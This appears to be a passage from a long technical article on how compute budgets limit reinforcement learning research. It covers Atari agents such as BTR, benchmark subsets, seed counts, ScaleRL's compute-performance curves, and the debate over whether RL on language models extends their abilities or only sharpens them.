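The same algorithm learned to finish the last level of Super Mario Galaxy, win races on Mario Kart Wii's Rainbow Road and beat all 15 opponents in a Mortal Kombat endurance mode. Clark and colleagues say nobody had solved these three-dimensional games with RL before. The Rainbow algorithm stopped improving before it completed any of them. To help the agent, the researchers read its progress from the console's memory to calculate rewards, reduced the number of available actions and, in the two Mario games, let it start from many points along the course. The games needed so much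 computing power that the desktop could run only four copies at once instead of 64.

Larger systems still score higher than BTR. MEME and Dreamer-v3 both reach 9.6 on the 60 Atari games, but Dreamer-v3 takes 7.7 days per game on an Nvidia A100, compared with 0.9 for BTR.

### A full study on one desktop

The time for a complete BTR study follows from the time for one run:

60 games × 4 seeds × 12 hours = 2,880 hours = 120 days

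At Rainbow's 35 hours per run, the same study would take 350 days. With five games instead of 60, BTR needs only 10 days, if five games are an acceptable substitute for the full set. The result also depends on the machine. Clark and colleagues timed BTR on several:

| Machine | Hours per run | 60 games, 4 seeds | 5 games, 4 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, RTX 4090 | 12 | 120 days | 10 days |
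| Server, one H100 | 15 | 150 days | 12.5 days |
| Server, one A100 | 22 | 220 days | 18 days |
| Desktop, RTX 2080 Ti | 32 | 320 days | 27 days |
| Desktop, RTX 3070 | 52 | 520 days | 43 days |

The fast desktop beat both servers, although their GPUs cost many times more. Clark and colleagues explain that the main bottleneck was running the games, which depends on the number and speed of the CPU cores. A university that spends its whole budget on GPUs could therefore end up with a slower machine for this kind of work. The RTX 3070 desktop was the slowest even though it had a newer processor than the RTX 2080 Ti machine, and the CPU does not obviously explain that result.

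The 120 days cover only the finished algorithm. An ablation study of the six additions, like Rainbow's, needs seven versions of the agent. Running them takes at least 70 days with five games and 840 days with 60. Clark and colleagues ran their ablations on five games. They tested early ideas with one run on each of three games, which takes about a day and a half per idea on the desktop, and acknowledged that these early tests were not statistically significant.

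They used university clusters as well as desktops, and Daley and Amato used four computers with several GPUs each to train on their 49 games. Either method can run on one desktop, but neither group did all its research on one.

### Slow simulators and large networks

These savings depend on a fast simulator. At AI2-THOR's 10 frames per second per core, four cores would need about 58 days to produce the 200 million observations in one of Beeching's runs. Better training software cannot remove that delay, because the simulator itself is slow. Memory can also be a limit, and Beeching told IEEE Spectrum that Sample Factory might struggle with memory-intensive simulators such as Habitat.

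GPUs have made some realistic simulation much faster, but the speed varies greatly with the physics being simulated. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, runs a task of balancing a pole on a cart at 2.03 million steps per second on an RTX 4090. When the task is to push a soft, deformable object, the speed drops to 8,860 steps per second, and running more than about 512 copies of the simulation at once doesn't increase it. Simulating 150 million steps would take 74 seconds in the first case and 4.7 hours in the second. One 4.7-hour run is manageable, but 240 would take 47 days, not counting the time to train the network.

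A large network removes the advantage of a fast simulator. In PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0*, networks with about 150,000 weights train at 2 to 4 million steps per second, and networks with 2 to 3 million weights train at 0.5 to 1 million. Karten and colleagues found that simulation, which often takes 50–90% of training time, took at most 4% when they used their fast single-agent simulators to train a network with 200 million weights.

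BTR's network has 2.9 million weights, whereas even a modest language model has 8 billion. At two bytes each, the language model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, and the gradients for updating all of them take up another 16. Together they already exceed the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090.

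## Do conclusions from small experiments hold at large scale?

A group with one machine has to run smaller experiments, with simpler games, fewer games, fewer seeds or a smaller model. Broad findings from these experiments often hold at large scale, but rankings of closely matched methods often change, and some failures appear only in long runs. Most of the evidence for this comes from well-equipped groups, because checking a small experiment requires running the large one.

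### Rainbow on small tasks

After estimating what the Rainbow study had cost, Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether DeepMind would have reached the same conclusions on much smaller tasks. They used two sets:

- Four classic control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and rocking a car back and forth until it can climb a hill (MountainCar). The agents trained on a CPU, and even the slowest task took under two hours. Results are averages of 100 runs.
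- Five MinAtar games, which are miniature versions of Asterix, Breakout, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders on a 10-by-10 grid. A run took 12 to 14 hours on a P100 GPU, and results are averages of 10 runs.

They added each of Rainbow's six improvements to the original DQN, one at a time, and then removed each one from the full Rainbow agent. Counting the two unmodified agents, this makes 14 agents. The MinAtar part of the comparison would therefore need about

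14 agents × 5 games × 10 runs × 13 hours = 9,100 GPU-hours

or just over a year on one P100, without the search for good learning rates. The same 14 agents on 57 full Atari games, with five runs of five days each, would need about 479,000 GPU-hours. The miniature games cut the cost by a factor of about 50 while allowing twice as many runs.

The main conclusion held. The value of each improvement varied from task to task, as it had in DeepMind's study, and the agent that combined all six performed best overall.

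Some of the details changed. The DeepMind team had found that the most important improvements were replaying surprising experiences more often and counting several steps of reward before relying on a prediction, but both helped less on the control tasks. Distributional RL, the part of Rainbow that predicts a range of rewards instead of an average, sometimes hurt performance. Adding it to DQN alone lowered scores on Acrobot and Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow raised scores on some tasks, including MountainCar and Seaquest.

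In their summary of the paper, Obando-Ceron and Castro suggest that distributional RL may need either another of the improvements or a network with convolutional layers, which process images. In the control tasks, the agent receives only a few numbers, such as a position and a speed, so its network has no such layers. On MinAtar, where the network has a convolutional layer, distributional RL was the most useful single addition. Results from a small task can therefore be misleading if it lacks the part of the large task that makes a method work.

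Results on MinAtar could also be misleading. Munchausen RL, one of the additions in Beyond The Rainbow (BTR), brought no clear gain there to an agent that already used implicit quantile networks, so a group that had tested it only on MinAtar could reasonably have dropped it. Yet the same combination had set a record on full Atari, and when Clark and colleagues removed Munchausen RL from BTR, the agent's score on Phoenix fell from about 330,000 to 184,000.

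Obando-Ceron and Castro also made a discovery on the small tasks and then tested it at full scale. It concerned the loss function, which turns the network's prediction error e into the number that training minimises. DQN normally uses the Huber loss:

- e² / 2 if the error is between −1 and 1
- |e| − 1/2 if it is larger

The Huber loss keeps a few large errors from dominating an update, whereas the simpler mean-squared error squares every error, however large. Mean-squared error gave much better results on all nine small tasks, and plain DQN trained with it sometimes outperformed the full Rainbow agent.

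They then trained DQN on 60 full Atari games with five runs each, using both losses and two optimisers (procedures for turning gradients into changes of the weights). Mean-squared error with Adam clearly beat DeepMind's original combination of the Huber loss with RMSProp. When both losses were used with RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better. The small-scale finding therefore held on the full games only with Adam. The small experiments could not have revealed this condition because they all used Adam.

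At five days per run, the check would take

4 combinations × 60 games × 5 runs × 5 days = 6,000 GPU-days

or 144,000 GPU-hours, about 16 times as much as the MinAtar comparison. A university group could have found the effect on small tasks but would have struggled to confirm it. Obando-Ceron and Castro published the work from Google Research.

### Five games instead of 57

Another way to save compute is to keep the full-size games but use fewer of them. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, collected published scores for 62 algorithms and searched about four million sets of five games for the one that best predicted an algorithm's median score over all 57. Their prediction is a weighted sum on a logarithmic scale:

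log₁₀(1 + predicted median) = Σ cᵢ · log₁₀(1 + zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the score on game i, scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 100, and cᵢ is the weight that linear regression assigns to the game. Scores below random play count as zero.

The best set of five Atari games was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Scores on these games predict the median score on the full benchmark to within about 10%, using less than a tenth of the compute. The choice of games matters more than their number. The seven games in DeepMind's first Atari paper give an error of about 39%, while Name This Game alone gives 27%.

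Predictions with an error of 10% can separate a very strong algorithm from a weak one, but they can't reliably rank close competitors. Aitchison and colleagues report true medians of 237 for IQN and 227 for Rainbow, but their predicted medians are 215 and 225, which reverses the order. They also prove that no subset of games can always preserve the order, since two algorithms can tie on every game in the subset and differ on a game outside it.

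The weights also come from past algorithms, and a new algorithm may have different strengths. Clark and colleagues used Atari-5 for their ablation study and found that its prediction for BTR differed significantly from the true median. They still considered it useful for comparing versions of BTR, but also reported the interquartile mean over the five games. They could discover the error only because they had also trained BTR on the full set of games.

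A small benchmark of this kind depends on large experiments that others have already run. Aitchison and colleagues took most of their scores from the website Papers with Code. Of the 17 algorithms it listed with results on all 57 games, 16 came from Google or DeepMind.

### Few seeds and false rankings

Tasks that need a lot of computing power also limit how many random seeds researchers can run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how often using few seeds leads to wrong conclusions. They trained five algorithms designed to learn from two or three hours of play, running each one 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, for 13,000 runs in all. They then drew small groups of these runs at random 100,000 times to see what a study with only a few runs might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used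 three or five runs.

Many published medians were far too high or too low. The published scores put the algorithm OTR ahead of DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. A third algorithm, CURL, had also appeared to beat DER, because its scores counted the best result instead of the final one. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored well above CURL.

They found that reliable medians on this benchmark take 50 to 100 runs. Confirming that one algorithm was 25% better than another took 25 runs, and confirming a 10% advantage took 100.

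A simple calculation shows why a few runs are not enough. Suppose one algorithm is truly better than another by half a standard deviation of the run-to-run variation, and scores follow a normal distribution. If a study runs each algorithm N times, the worse one will have the higher average with probability

P = Φ( −0.5 / √(2/N) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ranking is wrong 27% of the time with three runs, 21% with five, 6% with 20 and 0.6% with 50.

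Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single number. To calculate it, they draw a new sample from each game's runs, allowing repeats, and recompute the overall score. They do this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Combined with the interquartile mean, this makes better use of a handful of runs, but it can't substitute for more runs. With only three, the range tends to be too narrow.

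Even an accurate average can hide failures. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two widely used algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. One of them, PPO, failed in 30% of its runs on a task that required swinging up a pendulum. In a study with five seeds, there would be a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that none of the runs failed. More runs give a more precise average, but the algorithm still fails 30% of the time. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore recommend reporting the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs. They acknowledge that running enough trials for sound evidence takes substantial compute, a high barrier for large experiments.

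Researchers can repeat experiments many more times on small tasks. Obando-Ceron and Castro first tried 10 runs on the control tasks, found the results inconclusive, and went up to 100 with little extra computing. Five runs on each of the 50 or more games in the full Atari benchmark take over 1,000 GPU-days, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A hundred runs per game would therefore take over 20,000 GPU-days, or about 55 years on one GPU. Researchers with limited compute often have to choose between precise results on a small task and rough results on the task that interests them.

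### ScaleRL's curve

With language models, one long run can use up a university group's entire budget. Khatri and colleagues, who introduced a training recipe called ScaleRL in 2025, looked for a way to judge recipes without running each one to the end. A recipe is the full set of training choices, such as the update rule, the batch size and the maximum length of an answer. The team did most of the work at Meta, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all.

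They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and after every 100 updates they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. They then fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the pass rate at that point, the share of answers that are correct.
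- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

The curve rises slowly, then faster, then levels off. To fit it, the team left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress often follows a different pattern. They tried many pairs of values for A and C_mid, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the team treated differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

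Khatri and colleagues tested individual choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Some choices changed the performance ceiling. For example, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Others, such as how to normalise the rewards, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling.

The researchers combined the best options into ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most reversals hardly changed the performance ceiling. Even the higher numerical precision now made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, although it still helped a larger one. How much a choice helped depended on the other choices, as it had with distributional RL in the Rainbow experiments.

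Some training recipes that did better at small compute budgets did worse at large ones. Raising the limit on a model's output from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, so the model learned more slowly at first. But it also raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, and the slower recipe eventually outperformed the faster one. Larger batches had a similar effect.

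Other recipes became unstable, the team's starting recipe after about 3,500 GPU-hours and a version of DeepSeek's after about 6,000. In both cases, a growing share of answers was being cut off at the length limit. A curve that only rises towards a ceiling cannot represent such a collapse, so training can fit the curve well early on and still collapse later. Khatri and colleagues suggest watching the share of cut-off answers as a warning sign. At their usual batch size, training generally became unstable once that share reached 10–15%.

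For the largest run, they fitted the curve to data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and then continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, would have done much worse. Fitted to the same data, it predicted that the model would eventually answer every problem correctly.

The forecast was easier than the size of the run suggests. The published values for this run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70) imply that the model had made 93% of its total possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000. The team therefore predicted only the last 5% or so of the improvement from the first half of the run. This is useful to a company deciding whether to continue, but a group with four GPUs would need about 17 months to reach 50,000 GPU-hours.

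### Two recipes that cross

In an invented example, a small group compares two recipes that both start from a pass rate of 0.2 and have B = 1. Recipe 1 has a ceiling of 0.55 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. Recipe 2 has a ceiling of 0.65 and a midpoint of 6,000 GPU-hours.

Recipe 1: R(C) = 0.2 + 0.35 · C / (C + 2,000)

Recipe 2: R(C) = 0.2 + 0.45 · C / (C + 6,000)

The curves cross where 0.35 · (C + 6,000) = 0.45 · (C + 2,000), which gives C = 12,000 GPU-hours.

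| GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 672 | 1 week | 0.288 | 0.245 |
| 4,000 | 42 days | 0.433 | 0.380 |
| 12,000 | 125 days | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 years | 0.543 | 0.625 |

A group with four GPUs would see recipe 1 ahead for the first four months. Its measurements would be correct, and recipe 1 is the better choice for runs shorter than 12,000 GPU-hours, but the group would be wrong to recommend it for a run of 100,000.

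In principle the group could fit both curves early and see the crossing in advance. The difficulty is that the early part of a run says little about the ceiling. Well below the midpoint, the curve with B = 1 is almost a straight line:

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) · C / C_mid

The data then determine only the ratio of the total gain to the midpoint. A curve with a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 4,000 has the same ratio as recipe 2, and after a week on four GPUs it gives a pass rate of 0.243, compared with 0.245 for recipe 2. Even in a test with 16,000 answers, chance alone produces errors of about 0.003, so the group could not reliably tell whether recipe 2 would level off at 0.50, below recipe 1, or at 0.65, above it.

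### Forecasts on a small budget

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion weights to play chess, because a full set of experiments on ordinary language models would have cost too much. Most of their RL runs ended long before performance levelled off, and they concluded that they could not reliably estimate the ceiling from such runs. They instead fitted a simpler rule, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed amount to the score. The rule describes the range of budgets they measured and does not predict where improvement stops.

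Shen and colleagues found that, for a model with 20 million weights, the best share of total compute to devote to RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Someone who tested only the smallest budget might have concluded that RL should get little compute at any scale. They also found that a model's pre-training loss predicted how well it would solve chess puzzles after RL, and they saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-weight model trained on mathematics. A small group may therefore learn more from runs at several small budgets than from one run at the largest budget available to it.

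Forecasts can reach much further in games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a rating modelled on the Elo system in chess rises smoothly with compute, while an agent's average score does not. With this rating, the researchers could extrapolate performance over up to a hundredfold increase in compute, compared with a two- to threefold increase in ScaleRL's published tests. If forecasts for language models reached as far as those for games, researchers could predict the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from one of 1,000 GPU-hours, which takes about ten days on four GPUs.

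Results may also fail to carry over from one model to another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and a Gemma model with 12 billion on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. How reliably curves fitted early in training predicted later performance also varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. A small group that studies one model on one subject therefore has weak grounds for predicting results for other models or subjects.

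### Who pays to establish the curves

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, looked for rules that would tell other researchers how to spend a given budget. They measured the budget in rollouts:

C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of problems in each update, n the number of answers to each problem and M the number of updates. A budget of 512,000 rollouts, for example, allows 1,000 updates with 32 problems and 16 answers each, or only 31 updates with 512 answers each. The team calls a rule predictable if researchers can estimate it from small budgets and extend it to larger ones.

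In one set of experiments, the best number of answers per problem rose with the computing budget and then levelled off. With few answers per problem, the model improved quickly but stopped improving sooner, so this is another case where the best setting in a short test is not the best in a long one. The pattern held for three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, on both easy and hard problems.

The level at which more answers per problem stop helping depended much more on the setup. On a set of 6,000 easy problems, the best number was 512, and raising it as far as 2,048 brought no further gain. With only 500 problems, the best number was 256. It was lower on hard problems and varied between models. Hard problems also gave noisier results, and when the team fixed the total number of answers per update, the best way to divide them between problems no longer followed a steady trend on them. Two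 common safeguards that helped on easy problems destabilised training on hard ones, so stable training required different settings.

A small group therefore knows, without running its own experiments, that a larger compute budget will probably call for more answers per problem, and that a test with few answers may make the wrong setting look better. But to find the exact number for a new model and a new set of problems, it needs runs long enough to show where the gains stop.

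Establishing the rule took about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, which would take four of those chips about 3.4 years. The researchers work at the University of California San Diego, Carnegie Mellon University and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and a cluster at Carnegie Mellon provided part of the compute. So universities can do this kind of research if they have a large cluster and can reserve enough of it.

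Researchers also need new training runs when the models or recipes change. The analysis itself adds almost no expense, because Khatri and colleagues have released their code for fitting the curves. In their 16,000-GPU-hour tests, they used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to fit the curve and the rest to check it. Ignoring differences between chips, one such test would take 167 days on four GPUs, or a week on the 96 GPUs that a single account can use at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Comparing two recipes with three seeds each would take six times as long.

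## What can outsiders find out about reinforcement learning on language models?

Groups without a large cluster have learned a good deal by training small language models and testing models that others released. Since 2025, their training runs have taken from tens to tens of thousands of GPU-hours. They have had more trouble finding out what much longer training would do, and nearly all of them start from weights that a company chose to publish.

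### Small models and short runs

A consumer GPU cannot hold the gradients for every weight of an 8-billion-weight model, but a group rarely needs to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. With B at 4,096 by 32 and A at 32 by 4,096, LoRA trains only the 262,144 numbers in B and A, or 1.6% as many. The chip still has to hold the full model, but it needs gradients only for B and A. Tina, a 2025 project at the University of Southern California, used LoRA on a model with 1.5 billion weights and reported a cost of about $9 to train and test its best version.

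In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) used LoRA to train a 9-billion-weight Qwen model to write prompts for another language model. The trained model reads the other model's scored attempts at ten questions from a task, then writes new instructions. Its reward is the share of those questions that the other model then answers correctly. Each run used five Nvidia B200 chips in a commercial cloud: two for training, one for writing prompts and two for running the other model. A run of 12,800 attempts took 9 to 14 hours, or 45 to 70 GPU-hours, which would cost $225 to $350 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour.

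Singhal and colleagues trained a separate small model for each benchmark to write prompts for another model. On a set of logic puzzles, the other model answered 51.6% of questions correctly with the small model's prompts, compared with 44.8% with prompts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts from Claude Opus 5. The small model's prompts also worked best on a set of hard reasoning problems, but Claude's were clearly better on planning tasks. A cheap training run can therefore produce a model that beats a frontier model at a narrow skill. The error bars cover ten prompts from each model, not repeated training runs.

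General mathematical reasoning takes longer to train. He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, a project led from Tsinghua University, trained two models with 1.5 billion weights, each on 32 Nvidia A800 GPUs for about 15 days:

32 GPUs × 15 days × 24 hours = 11,520 GPU-hours per model

He and colleagues trained two models with the plain GRPO algorithm, keeping the same settings from start to finish, whereas similar projects had changed the settings in up to nine stages. At $2 per GPU-hour, training each model would cost about $23,000. Average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9% for one model and from 56.7% to 64.3% for the other. Adding two common refinements, a penalty for long answers and a more tolerant answer checker, lowered performance.

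The first model scored slightly higher than one from NVIDIA's ProRL project, which had reached 53.1% from the same starting point. He and colleagues say they used half as much compute. Their estimate counts every answer at its maximum length and assumes that ProRL discarded half the answers it generated. If ProRL discarded none, the two budgets are about equal.

Published papers mostly describe runs that worked, but *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the failures of a practitioner with one or a few GPUs. These were either A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory or H100s with 80. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 updates while accuracy fell. In another case, a ranking based on 36 test questions changed when Verma used 500. When problems like these waste a run, a small group loses a larger share of its budget than a company does.

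### Open recipes, rented chips and pooled chips

Small groups avoid much of the search for good settings by reusing published recipes. One of the most widely used is DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua released in 2025 with code and data. According to Verma, DAPO reported beating DeepSeek's R1-Zero method on the AIME competition with half as many updates, while a plain GRPO baseline scored far lower. He and his colleagues took their 17,000 training problems, answer checker and clipping rule from DAPO. The rule lets the probability of a token rise by up to 28% in one update, instead of the usual 20%, which keeps the model trying unlikely approaches for longer.

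Other parts of DAPO use more compute. It replaces every group of answers that are all right or all wrong with a new one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that this took three to six times as many samples per batch as other methods.

A fully open model comes with its training data, code and intermediate versions (checkpoints) as well as its final weights. The nonprofit institute Ai2 publishes its Olmo models this way, including the reasoning models in the Olmo 3 family of late 2025. Outsiders can study how such a model changes during training without paying to train it.

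Groups without suitable hardware can rent it, as Singhal and colleagues did. In October 2025 the American AI company Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service in which the customer writes the training loop and the company runs it on its own GPUs. Customers avoid much of the engineering work of running a cluster, but they still pay for the compute and can train only the models Tinker offers.

Another option is to pool chips at many sites. Answers to different prompts can be generated independently, like the self-play games that volunteers generated for Leela Zero, so slow connections between sites matter less for this step than for pre-training. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained the 32-billion-weight INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, with contributors around the world generating answers. Later that year, the company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia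 H200s.

### Pass@k and the case for sharpening

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University argued that RL mostly makes a language model more likely to produce solutions it could already find with enough attempts, an effect researchers call sharpening.

Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

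pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. In practice, researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of k contains a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Pass@256 can fall even as accuracy rises. For example, on a hypothetical test with two problems, a model might solve one 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time before RL, so its pass@1 is 5.5% and its pass@256 is about 96%. If after RL it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

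Yue and colleagues mostly tested RL models that other groups had trained and released. They compared each with the model it had started from on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23, including all 19 that the RL model solved.

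A model with many attempts has more chances to guess a numerical answer, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had solved 25 of these, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Results were similar on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

They also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 others:

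| Updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The drop in pass@256 corresponds to about 43 problems, but it did not appear with every algorithm. In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on these problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three matched or slightly exceeded the starting model. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, clearly raised pass@k at every number of attempts.

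### ProRL's longer run

ProRL, which NVIDIA published in May 2025, argued instead that long RL on varied tasks can teach new strategies. It described sharpening as typical of subjects such as mathematics, in which the starting model already has extensive training. Its developers started from a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. To keep a long run stable, they penalised drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. Khatri and colleagues put the run at about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours.

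The number of updates understates the difference from Yue's run, because ProRL's updates were larger. He and colleagues list 2,450 updates for ProRL's first version, each with 256 problems and at least 16 answers per problem:

- Yue and colleagues: 450 × 128 × 8 = 460,800 answers
- ProRL: 2,450 × 256 × 16 = about 10 million answers

ProRL trained on more than 20 times as many answers as the Tsinghua study by Yue and colleagues, so that study could not show what a run that large would do. Yue and colleagues left that question open.

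NVIDIA released ProRL's models, so others could test the claim. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, did this with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 per puzzle. Four of ProRL's own authors took part in the study. Instead of comparing only averages, the team recorded which questions each model solved at least once:

| Questions solved by | ProRL version 1 | ProRL version 2 |
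|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2,400 | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 36 | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 163 | 175 |
| Neither | 805 | 793 |

Some of the gains look real, because version 1 stayed ahead of the starting model on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tested. More often, training made the model far more reliable at problems it could already solve given enough attempts. On one graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

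Version 2 had about 1,000 more training updates than version 1. It gained 12 more questions and lost 12 more, so longer training did not improve the balance of gains and losses. Differences this small could be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average has only a 63% chance of solving it at all in 4,096 attempts. Chance is much less likely to explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

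These results support Yue and colleagues on mathematics, where version 2 gained nine questions and lost 62, but they contradict the strong claim that RL never adds anything. The measure is oddly demanding because it gives the same credit for one success in 8,192 attempts as for being right every time. Someone who asks a model each question only once would much prefer ProRL's graph-colouring performance.

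### Evidence from 2026

Later studies have tried to find out when RL extends what a model can do, and the stage at which RL starts seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a pre-training checkpoint and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first learned from written solutions to the same questions, RL raised only pass@1. The researchers suspect that the written solutions left less for RL to discover. However, 32 attempts per question are too few to support a strong claim about what the model could not do before RL.

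Overall pass@k can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a noticeable fraction became solvable during training. As training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's.

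The hardest problems usually give GRPO no signal, because every answer in the group is wrong. To address this, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used three rounds of training. Each round measured which problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, gave it worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The new solutions came partly from a teacher, so this is evidence for RL combined with distillation.

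In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits both sides. They tested it on recognising handwritten digits, a problem small enough for almost any computer. They first trained a network on data in which the i-th most common digit appeared in proportion to i^−1.2, so the most common digit was about 16 times as frequent as the rarest. They then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the right digit and 0 for a wrong one. When the GRPO data contained mostly common digits or an even mixture, pass@k fell. When it contained mostly rare digits, pass@k rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. Pass@k did not decline in this way for a network that started from random weights.

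On this account, RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve where the model starts out weak, because there is little to forget, but in mathematics forgetting can cancel the gains from hard problems. Nguyen and colleagues found related patterns in language models, where training on mixed problems improved results on the easy ones far more than on the hard ones. The digit experiment is only an analogy, since its network chooses among ten digits and does not have to write a solution.

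The dispute continued into late 2026, partly over what counts as a new ability. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked the fully open OLMo-2-1B across 13 checkpoints. Pass@1 on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They call this sharpening because the model could already solve nearly all the problems, and because its internal signals did not distinguish sound reasoning from mistakes any better than before. But by Yue and colleagues' test, a rise in pass@256 counts against pure sharpening. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved, and suggests that RL sharpens what a model already does well and may add abilities just beyond that.

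### Who could afford to settle it

Universities could start this dispute because testing a released model does not require repeating its training. But a thorough test is expensive too. Wu and colleagues used at least 4,096 attempts on each of 1,547 mathematics questions. For one RL model and its starting point, that comes to

1,547 × 4,096 × 2 = about 12.7 million answers

which is more than the 10 million or so that ProRL trained on by the estimate above. Generating answers needs less memory than training and is easy to divide among machines, but it still takes a lot of GPU time.

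Training was the tighter limit. Yue and colleagues tried 32 answers per problem instead of eight, which might have helped the model explore, and pass@128 improved. They stopped after 220 updates for lack of resources, before the model had finished learning. In GPU-hours, and ignoring differences between chips, the runs compare as follows:

| Run | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| RLPE, one benchmark | 45–70 | 11–18 hours |
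| JustRL, one model | 11,520 | 120 days |
| ProRL | 16,000 | 167 days |
| Largest ScaleRL run | 100,000 | 2.9 years |

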